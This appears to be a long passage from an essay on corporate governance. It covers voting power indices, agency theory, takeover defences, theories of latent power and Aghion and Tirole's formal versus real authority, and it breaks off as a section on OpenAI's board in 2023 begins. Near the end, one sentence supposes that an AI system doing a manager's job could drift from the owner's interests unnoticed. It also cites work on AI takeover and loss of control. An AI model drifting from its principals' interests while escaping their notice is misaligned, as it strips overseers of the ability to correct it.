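A fixed threshold such as 20 per cent does not account for how the other shares are divided. The economist Dennis Leech has measured power with a voting power index, which does. The index is calculated by listing every way the other shareholders could vote for or against a proposal, then finding the fraction of cases in which a given shareholder's votes decide whether it passes.

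Leech (2001), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, gives the example of a company with three shareholders who own 49, 49 and 2 per cent. The two larger shareholders can vote in four ways: both for, both against, or one each way in either order. The 2 per cent holder decides the outcome only in the two cases where they disagree, so its power index is one half. Each 49 per cent holder also has an index of one half, because any two of the three shareholders make a majority.

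In Leech's second example, one shareholder has 30 per cent and seventy others have 1 per cent each, and a proposal needs 51 per cent to pass. The large holder decides the result whenever between 21 and 50 of the small holders are in favour. If each small holder votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the number in favour will almost always be near 35. The large holder is therefore decisive in more than 99.9 per cent of possible votes, while each small holder is decisive in about one in 7,300. The large holder has thirty times as many shares as a small holder but several thousand times as much voting power, even though the small holders together own 70 per cent of the company.

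A moderate block of shares gives its holder more power when the other shares are scattered. Leech calculated a power index for shareholders in 444 British companies that had no majority shareholder, using share registers from 1985 and 1986 that listed every holding above 0.25 per cent. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22 per cent of the shares and an index above 99 per cent. At the retailer Liberty, the two largest shareholders each had about 22 per cent, and each had an index of only about 50 per cent. Holdings of 20 to 30 per cent gave control in many companies but not in many others. Largest shareholders with less than 15 per cent seldom had much power alone.

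Groups of shareholders were much stronger. Leech counted the six largest holders as having control if, voting as a single bloc, they would decide the result in at least 99.99 per cent of possible votes. They passed this test in more than three quarters of the companies, and in most of these they did not own a majority of the shares. In about 8 per cent of them, they owned only between 20 and 30 per cent. The ten largest holders would have passed in nearly every company.

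Aminadav and Papaioannou applied a related measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, to their 26,843 companies. It gives different weights to the possible combinations of votes, and Leech considers it less suitable for shareholders' meetings. By this measure, 51.1 per cent of the companies had a controlling shareholder, compared with 46.3 per cent under the 20 per cent rule, and the two methods agreed on nine companies in ten. Most disagreements were over companies whose controlling shareholder had less than 20 per cent, such as the Canadian investment firm Onex, which Gerald Schwartz controlled with about 13 per cent because no other shareholder had nearly as much. The index also showed that some shareholders above the 20 per cent threshold lacked control. At the Russian gas producer Novatek, one shareholder had 28 per cent but could not control the company alone because others had 23, 16 and 9.4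 per cent.

### Where the passive shareholders' votes go

The index assumes that every shareholder votes, that each is equally likely to vote for or against, and that no shareholder's vote depends on another's. It does not depend on what the vote is about, yet if a proposal would plainly ruin the company, all shareholders will vote against it and nobody's votes will be decisive. Leech acknowledges this and intends the index for decisions where informed people could reasonably disagree, such as a choice between two candidates for chief executive. He also does not consider whether shareholders have enough reason to take part, and the controlling groups he describes are only potential ones.

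The most important of these assumptions for the separation thesis is that small shareholders vote independently of one another. Take a company with one 5 per cent holder and 9,500 others who own 0.01 per cent each. If the small holders vote independently, they will on average give a proposal 47.5 per cent of the total vote, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The 5 per cent holder decides the result as long as their support falls between 45 and 50 per cent, and it will fall outside that range about three times in ten million. On Leech's method, the 5 per cent holder therefore has working control of the company.

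Suppose that small holders with 40 per cent of the shares take no interest in the company and sign the form that management sends them. The board's nominees then cast 40 per cent of the votes as a bloc. The remaining 5,500 small holders will divide almost evenly, with about 27.5 per cent of the total vote on each side. If the board opposes a proposal, the 5 per cent holder can raise the vote in favour to only about 32.5 per cent. To win, that holder would need the support of about 82 per cent of the remaining small holders. This practically never happens if they vote independently, so the board's bloc almost always decides the outcome.

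If the same 40 per cent of shares are not voted at all, and only votes cast are counted, a majority is anything above 30 per cent of the company's shares. The small holders who vote split roughly evenly, with about 27.5 per cent on each side, so the 5 per cent holder again decides the result nearly every time.

The same list of shareholders can thus give control to either the 5 per cent holder or the board, depending on who receives the votes of indifferent shareholders. Means and Leech can reach opposite conclusions from identical figures because they make different assumptions about these votes. Leech expects that allowing for shareholders who do not bother to vote would make large holders look even stronger, since they would face fewer opponents. This is correct for shareholders who stay silent, but those who return the company's form strengthen the board instead. The assumption of 40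 per cent is not excessive, since AT&T's directors had 36 per cent through a trust agreement when they turned Clarence Mackay away.

Small shareholders also read the same newspapers and see the same fall in the share price, so they may turn against a board together instead of voting independently. This makes the board's position less secure than the calculation implies. A challenger who needs 82 per cent of the uncommitted votes has no chance if those votes are random, but has some chance just after a scandal at the company.

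### Where the separation thesis holds

The thesis fits large American and British companies best, as long as no founder or family has kept control of the votes. It doesn't fit most large companies in continental Europe, or family and state companies in much of the rest of the world, very well. It also fits many smaller American companies badly, although Holderness's and Becht's counts differ on how many. Of the 26,843 companies that Aminadav and Papaioannou examined, only 9 per cent had no shareholder above 5 per cent. These companies were larger than average, with 15 per cent of the total market value.

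Newer American figures show that large companies still lack dominant owners but that their shares are less scattered than they were. In *The ownership structure of U.S. corporations*, Lewellen and Lewellen (2021) combined companies' and investment institutions' filings for 2017. On average, weighted by company size, insiders and affiliated holders owned only 5.2 per cent of a company, while institutions such as fund managers and pension funds owned 73.7 per cent. The five largest institutions together held 27.6 per cent and the ten largest 37.1 per cent, whereas the twenty largest shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 2.7 per cent. A challenger would have had to contact 27 institutions to reach the holders of half the shares.

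These institutions, some of which run index funds, are also usually the largest shareholders. According to *Mavericks, Universal, and Common Owners*, the largest shareholder was an activist, an insider or a non-financial blockholder at no more than a fifth of America's largest companies over two decades.

No single institution controls such a company in Means's sense, but a handful of them together could. Suppose that the board of Lewellen and Lewellen's average company received, by default, the votes of all shares not held by institutions, about 26 per cent of the total. The ten largest institutions would still have more votes than the board, and they would need only a little over a third of the other institutions' votes for a majority. American rules allow a challenger to seek the proxies of up to ten shareholders without the filings that a public contest requires. The ten institutions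 would still have to agree that the directors should be removed.

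## Managers as agents of the shareholders

Economists have replied to Berle and Means that shareholders delegate the running of a company because managers are better at it. This argument does not depend on every company having a large shareholder. A person who hires a lawyer or a builder also leaves decisions to someone with different interests, and few people would say that the client has lost power over the case or the house. On this view, shareholders expect managers to act in their own interests sometimes, so they pay less for the shares and favour arrangements that keep managers in line.

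Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave this view its standard form. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. They divided the agency cost of this relationship into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes inspection, budget limits and pay schemes. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good behaviour, for example through an outside audit. The residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

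The remedy depends on what managers do wrong. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, distinguish low effort, perks, needless growth and self-dealing. Berle and Means worried mostly about self-dealing, while Jensen and Meckling built their model around perks. A manager who spends a dollar of the company's money on a grander office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, so even a modest shareholding can deter the spending. The same shareholding is a weaker deterrent to pocketing the dollar, because the manager then gains all of it. Ma and Shleifer think this is why Berle and Means relied on the law and Jensen and Meckling on incentives.

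### Who pays for the perks

Suppose a company would be worth $1 million if its manager spent nothing on perks. Measured in thousands of dollars, an amount *x* spent on perks is worth 20√*x* to the manager. A manager who owns a fraction *a* of the company bears only *ax* of the cost, and so chooses *x* to maximize 20√*x* − *ax*. One more dollar of perks is worth 10/√*x* dollars to the manager and costs the manager *a* dollars, so spending stops where 10/√*x* = *a*, which gives *x* = 100/*a*².

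A founder who owns the whole company spends 100 on perks worth 200 to the founder, for a net gain of 100. If the founder sells half the shares and stays on as manager, spending on perks rises to 400. The perks are then worth 400, so the net gain is zero and the sale has destroyed 100 of value.

| In thousands of dollars | Spent on perks | Value of company | Price paid for half | Founder's money and perks |
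|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder keeps all the shares | 100 | 900 | none sold | 1,100 |
| Buyer expects no change | 400 | 600 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Buyer foresees the change | 400 | 600 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Buyer foresees it and an auditor limits perks | 144 | 836 | 418 | 1,076 |

A buyer who expects the founder to carry on as before pays 450 for shares that turn out to be worth 300, but one who foresees the extra spending pays 300, which leaves the founder 100 worse off than before the sale. Jensen and Meckling proved that the founder bears the whole loss whenever buyers predict the manager's behaviour correctly on average. The founder will still sell if the cash has a good enough use elsewhere.

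The founder also has a reason to accept supervision. In the last row of the table, an auditor who costs 20 holds spending on perks to 144. The residual loss falls from 100 to 4, and the total agency cost, including the auditor's fee, is 24. It does not matter whether the founder or the buyer hires the auditor, because the price of the shares adjusts.

This explains why people willingly buy shares in companies they will never run, but it explains little about their power. Jensen and Meckling assumed that the outside shares carry no votes, so outside shareholders pay a fair price but have no say. In a footnote, they observed that the right to hire and fire the manager is itself valuable, and they left the subject for a later paper. The founder in their example had control from the start and kept it, selling only a claim to part of the income, so nobody delegated power to the founder.

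The price also protects buyers only against what they foresee. If the directors later find a way to make themselves harder to remove, the shareholders at that time bear the loss.

The formula fails for the companies that interested Means. A manager with a tenth of the shares would spend 10,000 on perks, ten times what the company is worth, and chief executives of large companies own much less than that. In 1984, those of large American companies owned 1.0 per cent of the shares on average and 0.03 per cent at the median, according to figures cited in *A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control* (Holderness, 2003). Jensen and Meckling conceded that they had not worked out how their theory applies to such companies. Managers there do not spend the company's whole value on perks, so something other than their own shares must restrain them.

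### Boards and the job market

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, examined how companies' decision-making can restrain managers. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and setting the rewards. Managers who bear little of the cost of their mistakes can do less harm if other people approve their proposals and measure the results. In a large company, each level of management checks the level below, and the board checks the top managers.

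Fama and Jensen found boards with the power to hire, fire and pay top managers in business corporations, large professional partnerships, mutual insurers and non-profit organisations. They argued that such a widespread arrangement must help organisations survive, but they did not measure its effect. A private university has no shareholders, so if it separates proposing decisions from approving them in the same way as General Electric, the separation can hardly be a sign of shareholder power.

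The board may also be a weaker check on managers than it looks. Fama and Jensen expected inside managers to be the board's most influential members, because they know the business, and thought it natural for them to nominate the outside directors. They relied on the outsiders' wish to protect their reputations, since most are senior figures in other organisations. Means had described much the same arrangement as one in which managers chose their own successors.

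Fama (1980) argues in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that managers are disciplined mainly by the job market. Investors spread their money over many companies, so they have little reason to watch any one of them. A manager depends much more on a single company, because future employers will judge the manager by how it performed.

Fama's model shows how this could make a manager bear the cost of slacking. A year's results reflect luck as well as talent and effort, so employers adjust the manager's pay by only part of any unexpected gain or loss. If they adjust it by a fifth, a year of slacking that costs the company $100,000 lowers the manager's pay by $20,000 the next year, $16,000 the year after, $12,800 the year after that, and so on. If interest rates are zero, as Fama assumed, the cuts eventually add up to the full $100,000. A manager with twenty years left to work loses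 about 99 per cent of that amount through pay cuts, but one who retires in two years loses only 36 per cent. Many chief executives are closer to two years from retirement than to twenty.

Fama admitted that requiring pay revisions to be large enough "amounts to assuming the desired result" when the requirement is stated in general terms. He had evidence that stock markets value companies sensibly and suggested that the job market might value managers about as well. Even if it does, the pay revisions may be too small, because no salary cut could repay shareholders for a billion dollars lost on a bad acquisition.

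### Takeovers and the poison pill

The lawyer Henry Manne proposed a stronger restraint in 1965. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy enough shares to replace them and profit when the price recovers. A takeover avoids the free-riding that keeps small shareholders passive. If better managers would add $100 million to a company's value, a bidder who buys 60 per cent of the shares at the old price gains $60 million. In practice, shareholders who expect the improvement will hold out for a higher price, so the bidder has to share the gain with them. FEE, an American free-market foundation, presents Manne's argument that an active market for control limits managers' freedom as a direct reply to Berle and Means.

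That market was very active in the 1980s. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500, or 28 per cent, lost their independence during the decade. Some will have merged willingly, so bidders did not force out the managers of all 143, but the figure shows that size no longer made a company safe from takeover.

Boards defended themselves with the poison pill, a plan that makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive by issuing new shares to everyone except the bidder. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Martijn Cremers and colleagues describe this as the typical mechanism. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its pill takes effect when anyone acquires 20 per cent. If a bidder buys 20 million shares, the other shareholders can buy one new share at half price for each of the 80 million they hold. If they all do so, there are 180 million shares, the bidder's stake falls to 11 per cent,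 and each of its shares is worth less because the new ones were sold at a discount. The board can cancel the pill at any time, so a bidder must persuade the directors or replace them. Delaware's Supreme Court approved the device in 1985. The law firm behind it recalls the victory in The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill* (2011).

The gas supplier Airgas tested how far this power goes. Its rival Air Products made an offer that eventually reached $70 a share, but the Airgas board kept its poison pill in place. By December 2010, Air Products had its own nominees on the board. That month three financial advisers told the directors that $70 was too little. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, all the directors, including the Air Products nominees, then voted to reject the offer.

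In *Air Products and Chemicals* (February 2011), Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld Airgas's poison pill. He did not accept that a board can "just say no", and required the directors to show reasonable grounds for seeing the bid as a threat. But he concluded that the board ultimately holds the power to defeat an inadequate hostile offer. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011), this means the power does not belong to the shareholders generally or to any group of them.

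Hostile bids have been rare since the 1980s. Figures from the Cato Institute for 1990 to 2005 show that 0.57 per cent of American takeovers were hostile and 24 per cent of those succeeded. In Britain, which bans managers from using defensive tactics, 0.85 per cent were hostile and 43 per cent succeeded. These low totals do not show how much takeovers discipline managers, because some managers may behave well to avoid a bid. However, *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control has produced no meaningful benefits.

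### When states made takeovers harder

If the fear of takeover restrains managers, removing it should change what they do. Many American states made it possible to test this between 1985 and 1991 by passing business combination laws. These laws bar a hostile buyer from merging with the target company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board has approved beforehand, which makes it hard to finance a bid with the target's assets.

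A state's anti-takeover law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used this fact to measure the effects of protecting managers from takeover. Of two plants in New York, for example, one might belong to a Delaware company and the other to a Californian one. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Comparing many such plants, they found that protection raised production workers' wages by about 1 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. Protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so they did not grow. Their productivity fell, and their return on capital dropped by nearly 1 per cent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers who feel safe prefer a quiet life to expanding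 their companies.

The history of state takeover laws bears more directly on who holds power. Companies that feared a takeover bid could get the law changed, sometimes in an emergency session of the legislature. Executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's statute, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's.

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, challenged the method. Thirty-eight states had very strong anti-takeover laws until a Supreme Court decision undid them in 1982. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data include the years before that decision, when protection was therefore high rather than low. Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests from later studies of seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt. Once they allowed for other laws, court rulings and companies' own defences, the effect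 of business combination laws lost statistical significance for four of the seven. For five, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws. They did not rerun the comparisons of wages and plants, so the quiet life remains a reasonable but less secure reading of those figures.

Many legal scholars go further and doubt that the laws mattered at all, a dispute that Baker reviews. Any board could already adopt a pill, so a statute gave it little extra protection. In *Do takeover laws matter?*, Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2017) studied 17 kinds of takeover law from 1965 to 2014. They found that business combination and pill laws had no discernible effect on the number of hostile bids, but that laws requiring bidders to pay a fair price reduced it.

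Whether protection harms shareholders is just as uncertain. Cain and his co-authors found that companies with more legal protection were worth less, but *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) reports that laws strengthening the right to adopt a pill made companies worth more, especially innovative ones whose value lies in intangible assets. This may be because the market can easily undervalue such companies, and a secure board can refuse to sell them cheaply.

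### Pay and dismissal

Directors can also try to tie a manager's wealth to that of the shareholders. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found that a chief executive's wealth changed by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting salary, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. An executive who wasted $10 million of shareholders' wealth would therefore lose about $32,500.

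Ma and Shleifer think such figures can understate the incentive. In their example, a chief executive owns 5 per cent of a $1 billion company and has no other wealth. Wasting $100 million would cost this person $5 million, a tenth of everything they own, and few people value prestige that highly. The strength of this incentive depends heavily on the 5 per cent stake. An executive with the 1984 median stake of 0.03 per cent would have $300,000 in the company and lose $30,000.

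Shares and options made up almost none of American executives' pay in the early twentieth century, but most of it in the largest companies by the twenty-first. Ma and Shleifer note that companies often added them on top of salaries, whereas Jensen and Murphy had wanted them to replace part of the salary.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that executives had gained control over how their own pay was set. Directors who set a chief executive's pay often owe their seats to that person, and the main limit on what they grant is the outrage it might cause. This would explain why companies gave options that paid out when the whole stock market rose, let executives sell their shares early, and gave large sums to those who left after failing. On this account, pay is itself partly an agency cost. According to Ma and Shleifer, Jensen also came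 to see a danger in such pay, warning after the internet bubble that executives with overpriced shares would manipulate earnings and make bad acquisitions to keep the price up.

A board's bluntest sanction against a chief executive is dismissal. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards dismissed chief executives after poor results but did not separate poor management from bad luck very well. A chief executive's chance of being forced out doubled when the industry's performance fell from among the best to among the worst. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor put the rate of forced departures at about 2 per cent a year. To explain such a low rate, he had to assume that the average board acted as if replacing its chief executive would cost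 shareholders at least $200 million, and he attributed most of that figure to executives' hold on their jobs.

### Discipline without anyone deciding

Even if all these restraints worked perfectly and every manager did exactly what was best for shareholders, shareholders would not necessarily have power. A strict court could make the guardian in Means's example act entirely in the child's interest, but the child would still not make any of the decisions.

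Fama accepted this conclusion. He called ownership of the firm "an irrelevant concept" and wanted to dispel the idea that security holders own the firm, partly because it leads people to assume that security holders must control it. He therefore agreed with Berle and Means about who has power in the large corporation, but defended it against their view that this arrangement does harm.

One way to distinguish discipline of managers from shareholder power is to ask which restraints would remain if shares carried no votes. Employers would still look at a manager's record, and companies would still face competition. Heavy borrowing, which Jensen recommended in 1986 to stop managers wasting spare cash, would work as well as before because lenders enforce the payments. A board could still tie pay to the share price and dismiss a chief executive, though it would answer to someone other than the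 shareholders.

Without voting rights, takeovers would not survive, because a bidder buys shares in order to vote them. Ma and Shleifer conclude from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's work on votes and other decision rights that shareholders receive dividends because their votes give them power, through proxy fights and takeovers. If nobody could ever use the votes to remove managers, it is unclear why managers would pay out anything.

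Takeovers provide the strongest argument for inferring shareholder power from the discipline of managers, but the power belongs mainly to the bidder. Each dispersed shareholder decides only whether to sell. Together they can transfer control to a new owner, unless the board has adopted a poison pill, in which case they must first elect different directors.

### Whether directors are agents

Many lawyers object that economists wrongly describe managers as the shareholders' agents. In law, an agent acts under the principal's control, but directors have been free to refuse shareholders' orders since *Cuninghame*.

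Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) that directors are not the shareholders' agents. An engineer learns skills that are useful at only one company, a supplier builds a plant beside the company's factory, and investors put in money that they cannot withdraw. Any of them could exploit the others if put in charge, so Blair and Stout argued that they all do better by giving control to a board that belongs to none of them and divides the gains among them. Stephen Bainbridge, in *Director Primacy* (2003), agreed that directors are not agents but thought that they should still aim to increase shareholders' wealth. He gave the board the last word because thousands of investors with different information and aims cannot run a business by voting, and if they could review every decision, the authority to decide would pass from the board to them.

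Economists can reply that they use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. Jensen and Meckling's definition requires delegated decisions, not a right to give orders, and the problem of differing interests is the same whatever lawyers call the relationship. Economists can also point out that if the board is a neutral referee for the whole team, it is odd that shareholders can elect directors and sue them on the company's behalf, while engineers and suppliers can do neither.

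Blair and Stout answered that in a company with scattered shares, the vote is too weak to make the board serve shareholders alone. The disagreement about agency is therefore about how much power shareholders gain from the right to elect directors. When Air Products bid for Airgas, that right gave it less influence than it had hoped. Shareholders elected its nominees, but once in office those directors used their own judgement and turned the offer down.

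## Whether an unused right to decide is power

Most boards face no challenge at the annual meeting. This might mean that shareholders have no power, or that they have so much that directors avoid provoking them. In the argument against shareholder power, holding a firm's power means being able to determine its major decisions or who makes them, so the conclusion depends a good deal on what "able" means.

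### A capacity and its use

The social theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, treats power as a capacity that people can have without ever using it. Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he describes two common mistakes. The "exercise fallacy" is to equate power with its use, as political scientists did when they judged a group's power by how often it won open disputes. The "vehicle fallacy" is to equate power with the resources that go into it, such as wealth or weapons. The United States had far more military force than its opponents in Vietnam, but it lacked the power to get its way.

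The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy are both easy to commit when judging shareholders' power. Someone commits the exercise fallacy by concluding that a family with 60 per cent of the votes is powerless because it has never opposed the board. The vehicle fallacy is to conclude that the Pennsylvania Railroad's scattered shareholders were powerful because they together held all the votes. Lukes accepts that a group can have power, but only if it can overcome its coordination problems and act. The railroad's shareholders had a resource in their votes, and whether they also had the capacity to act together depends on how likely it was that a scandal or a rich challenger would unite them.

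The philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished "ableness", what people can do in the conditions that actually hold, from "ability", what they can do across a range of conditions. Lukes keeps the distinction but finds the terms artificial. A 5 per cent shareholder has ableness if the other holders are evenly split in this year's election, because that shareholder's votes would decide it. If the other holders all agree next year, the same 5 per cent decides nothing. Contented shareholders lack the ableness to dismiss the board today, since too few of them would vote for it, but they might be able to after a bad enough year. Leech's voting power index measures something close to ability, because it averages over every way the other holders might vote.

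Whether an unused right to decide counts as power depends on why someone is asking. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) sets out Morriss's three reasons for wanting a concept of power: to know who can bring about a result, to know whom to hold responsible, and to judge a society by how much its members are subject to others. An employee who wants a plant kept open this month needs to know who can keep it open as things stand. Unused power also counts when assigning responsibility. If a few large shareholders could remove a reckless board and choose not to, they share the blame for what it does.

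The third purpose also gives a reason to count unused power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in treating power over other people as an ability to control what they do, whether or not anyone uses it. So a majority shareholder who could dismiss a manager at any time has power over that manager, even if the two are friendly.

### What managers expect owners to punish

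A right can also affect decisions even when nobody uses it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a rule of anticipated reactions, under which people adjust their actions to the response they expect from others. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen kill a police officer without telling him. They know what he would want, and in one version they also fear what he would do if they failed him. Similarly, a chief executive who expects the largest shareholder to oppose a merger may abandon it, and the shareholder may never hear of the plan.

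Counting the times someone openly prevails misses the influence they have when others anticipate their reaction. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said that public opinion had forced the office to change policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Yet the officials who made policy discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move. They seldom had to reverse a policy because they usually predicted the reaction correctly.

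People can anticipate what a powerful person would do even if that person has no reputation for doing it. Abizadeh describes a government that keeps corporate taxes low because it knows a giant company would leave if they rose. The company need not have threatened to leave or done so before, since everybody knows what a profit-maximising business would do. An investor known for replacing directors might also change a board's behaviour on the day it buys a stake.

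An unused right to decide influences managers only if they know roughly what the owners want and believe that the owners would act, and they may be wrong on either point. Colonel Stewart of Standard Oil of Indiana evidently misjudged what Rockefeller could do. Managers can also be too cautious and give way to a shareholder who could not have won a vote, and that shareholder has influence until someone tests it.

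### Power or luck

Shareholders may also get what they want for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates his idea with countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because elected politicians have their own reasons to protect business.

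Lukes and Haglund reply that luck is a poor explanation for a benefit that the same people receive year after year. Investors influence politicians just by carrying on their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on what investors do with their money. Their power also varies between countries, with laws and institutions that people chose. Calling the result luck discourages people from asking who keeps those laws and institutions in place.

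The objection still applies to shareholders. A shareholder who receives a good dividend because competition or the job market kept the managers in line may have done nothing to bring that about and had no way to do so.

Dowding distinguished power from luck by whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests. Abizadeh's test is whether the result would follow a person's wishes if those wishes changed. The godfather passes, because his henchmen would try to carry out whatever he wanted. Suppose that most of a company's shareholders came to care more about reducing pollution than about profit. If the managers cut pollution because they expected trouble otherwise, the shareholders have power. If the managers kept pursuing profit because their bonuses depended on it, and the shareholders could not stop them, then the shareholders had been lucky to get the earlier profits.

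### Evidence of latent power

Evidence of latent power has to come from cases where the result depends on whether someone has it. Open disputes are the most obvious such cases. Clarence Mackay's failure at AT&T showed that 5 per cent of its shares was not enough. However, disputes are an unrepresentative sample, because people usually avoid a fight whose result they can predict.

Changes in owners' rights provide another test. If directors decide differently after a law makes them harder to remove, they had presumably been taking the possibility of removal into account. Bertrand and Mullainathan applied this kind of test in their study of anti-takeover laws, and the dispute over their results shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one law.

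Comparing companies can reveal whether large shareholders deter managers from making certain proposals. Suppose the managers of 100 companies with a 20 per cent shareholder propose ten wasteful mergers in a decade, while those of 100 similar companies without one propose thirty. If shareholders approve every merger, the voting records will show no sign of the large holders' influence. But the difference of twenty mergers would be evidence that the large holders deterred managers, unless they had bought into companies whose managers were already careful.

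Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, discuss the same problem inside companies. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting the count for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Another method is to see whom people in the organisation court. By that measure, a chief executive who visits the ten largest shareholders before announcing a plan is treating them as powerful.

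A claim of latent power should also be open to refutation. If someone counts every concession by managers as a sign of shareholder power, and every defeat as a case where shareholders didn't really try, no evidence could show that shareholders are weak. When shareholders have a strong interest in winning, spend heavily and still lose, it is reasonable to conclude that they lacked the power.

### The right to decide what contracts leave open

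One influential economic theory seems to rule out ownership without power, because it treats ownership as a form of control. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined owning an asset as holding residual control rights over it, meaning the rights to decide whatever contracts and law leave open. They started from the fact that no contract can provide for everything. A bakery might rent an oven under a lease that fixes the rent and the hours of use but does not cover converting the oven from oil to gas. If the question comes up, the oven's owner decides.

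These rights affect how people behave even before a dispute. If the baker spends money adapting recipes to the oven, the owner can later demand a higher rent for permission to convert the oven. A baker who foresees this may spend less on the recipes, or buy an oven.

Grossman and Hart's definition does not show that shareholders have power, because a company's machines belong to the company, and the board decides how to use them. Someone who adopts the definition can therefore restate Berle and Means's thesis without the word "owner" by saying that the people who receive the profits do not hold most of the residual control rights, and that it is uncertain how far they can control the board, which holds most of them.

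Even someone who clearly holds such a right may not make the decision in practice. The oven's owner may know nothing about ovens and agree to whatever the baker recommends.

### Formal and real authority

In their model, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They argue that one person can hold the right while another has control because the person with the right often knows less. They also observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

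In the model, an owner and a manager choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The owner finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the manager with probability *e*. An informed owner picks the project that is best for the owner. If only the manager is informed, the manager proposes a personal favourite, which also suits the owner with probability *c* and otherwise brings the owner nothing. The owner accepts, because rejecting the proposal would bring nothing and choosing another project blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

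The manager therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the best project is worth 1 to the owner, the owner's expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*ec*, before subtracting the cost of becoming informed. The table compares two owners when *c* is 0.8.

| | Owner informed (*E*) | Manager informed (*e*) | Owner decides | Manager decides | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive owner | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% | 30% | 0.74 |
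| Inattentive owner | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% | 90% | 0.77 |

The inattentive owner decides a tenth as often as the attentive one and earns slightly more. The inattentive owner also spends less on becoming informed, so the advantage is larger after subtracting that cost.

The inattentive owner's manager is better informed because managers gain from investigating only if nobody overrules them, so they work harder at it when the owner is less likely to know better. Suppose, for simplicity, that *e* always equals 1 − *E*. An owner who never investigates then gets 0.80, while one who is informed half the time gets only 0.70, because the manager investigates less. The owner gains from investigating only if it keeps them informed more than three quarters of the time.

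This depends on the manager's interests being close to the owner's. If *c* falls to 0.5, the attentive owner gets 0.65 and the inattentive one 0.50. With the figures in the table, the owner does better by being inattentive only when *c* is above about 0.75.

Owners are more likely to be inattentive when there are many of them, because they free-ride on one another's investigations. Aghion and Tirole show that, under ordinary assumptions about costs, equal partners together become less informed as their number grows, and the manager gains real authority.

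It is debatable whether an inattentive owner still has power. The owner could legally reject any proposal, but 95 per cent of the time would not know what to choose instead. This is like being allowed to open a safe without knowing the combination, except that the owner may be able to learn it. If becoming informed is merely tedious, the owner has the capacity to decide and is choosing not to use it, but if the business is too complicated for any outsider to judge, the owner lacks that capacity despite having the legal right.

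The answer also depends on which decisions matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. An owner who leaves every project to the manager, but could still change the company's aims or appoint someone else, has kept control at the level that Means thought decisive. The payoff of 0.77 does not show that the owner has this control, because a child with a good guardian may do just as well without having control. An owner who is informed only 5 per cent of the time might be slow to notice that *c* was falling because the interests of the manager, or of an AI system doing the manager's job, had drifted.

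Aghion and Tirole also consider an owner who lets the manager act without approval but can stop a project later at a cost. Their examples include proxy fights and takeovers. The owner steps in only when the loss from the manager's choice exceeds the cost of reversing it. For a holder with 5 per cent of the shares, a $1 million campaign that is certain to succeed is worthwhile only if the decision would lose the company more than $20 million. Managers who know this can ignore the holder on smaller matters but must be careful on larger ones. The unused right therefore gives the holder real power, but only over decisions whose expected loss exceeds a threshold, which rises as the holding shrinks.

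### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In the model, only a lack of information can keep the owner from prevailing. Events at OpenAI, however, showed that a body with full formal authority can make a decision and still fail to keep it in force.

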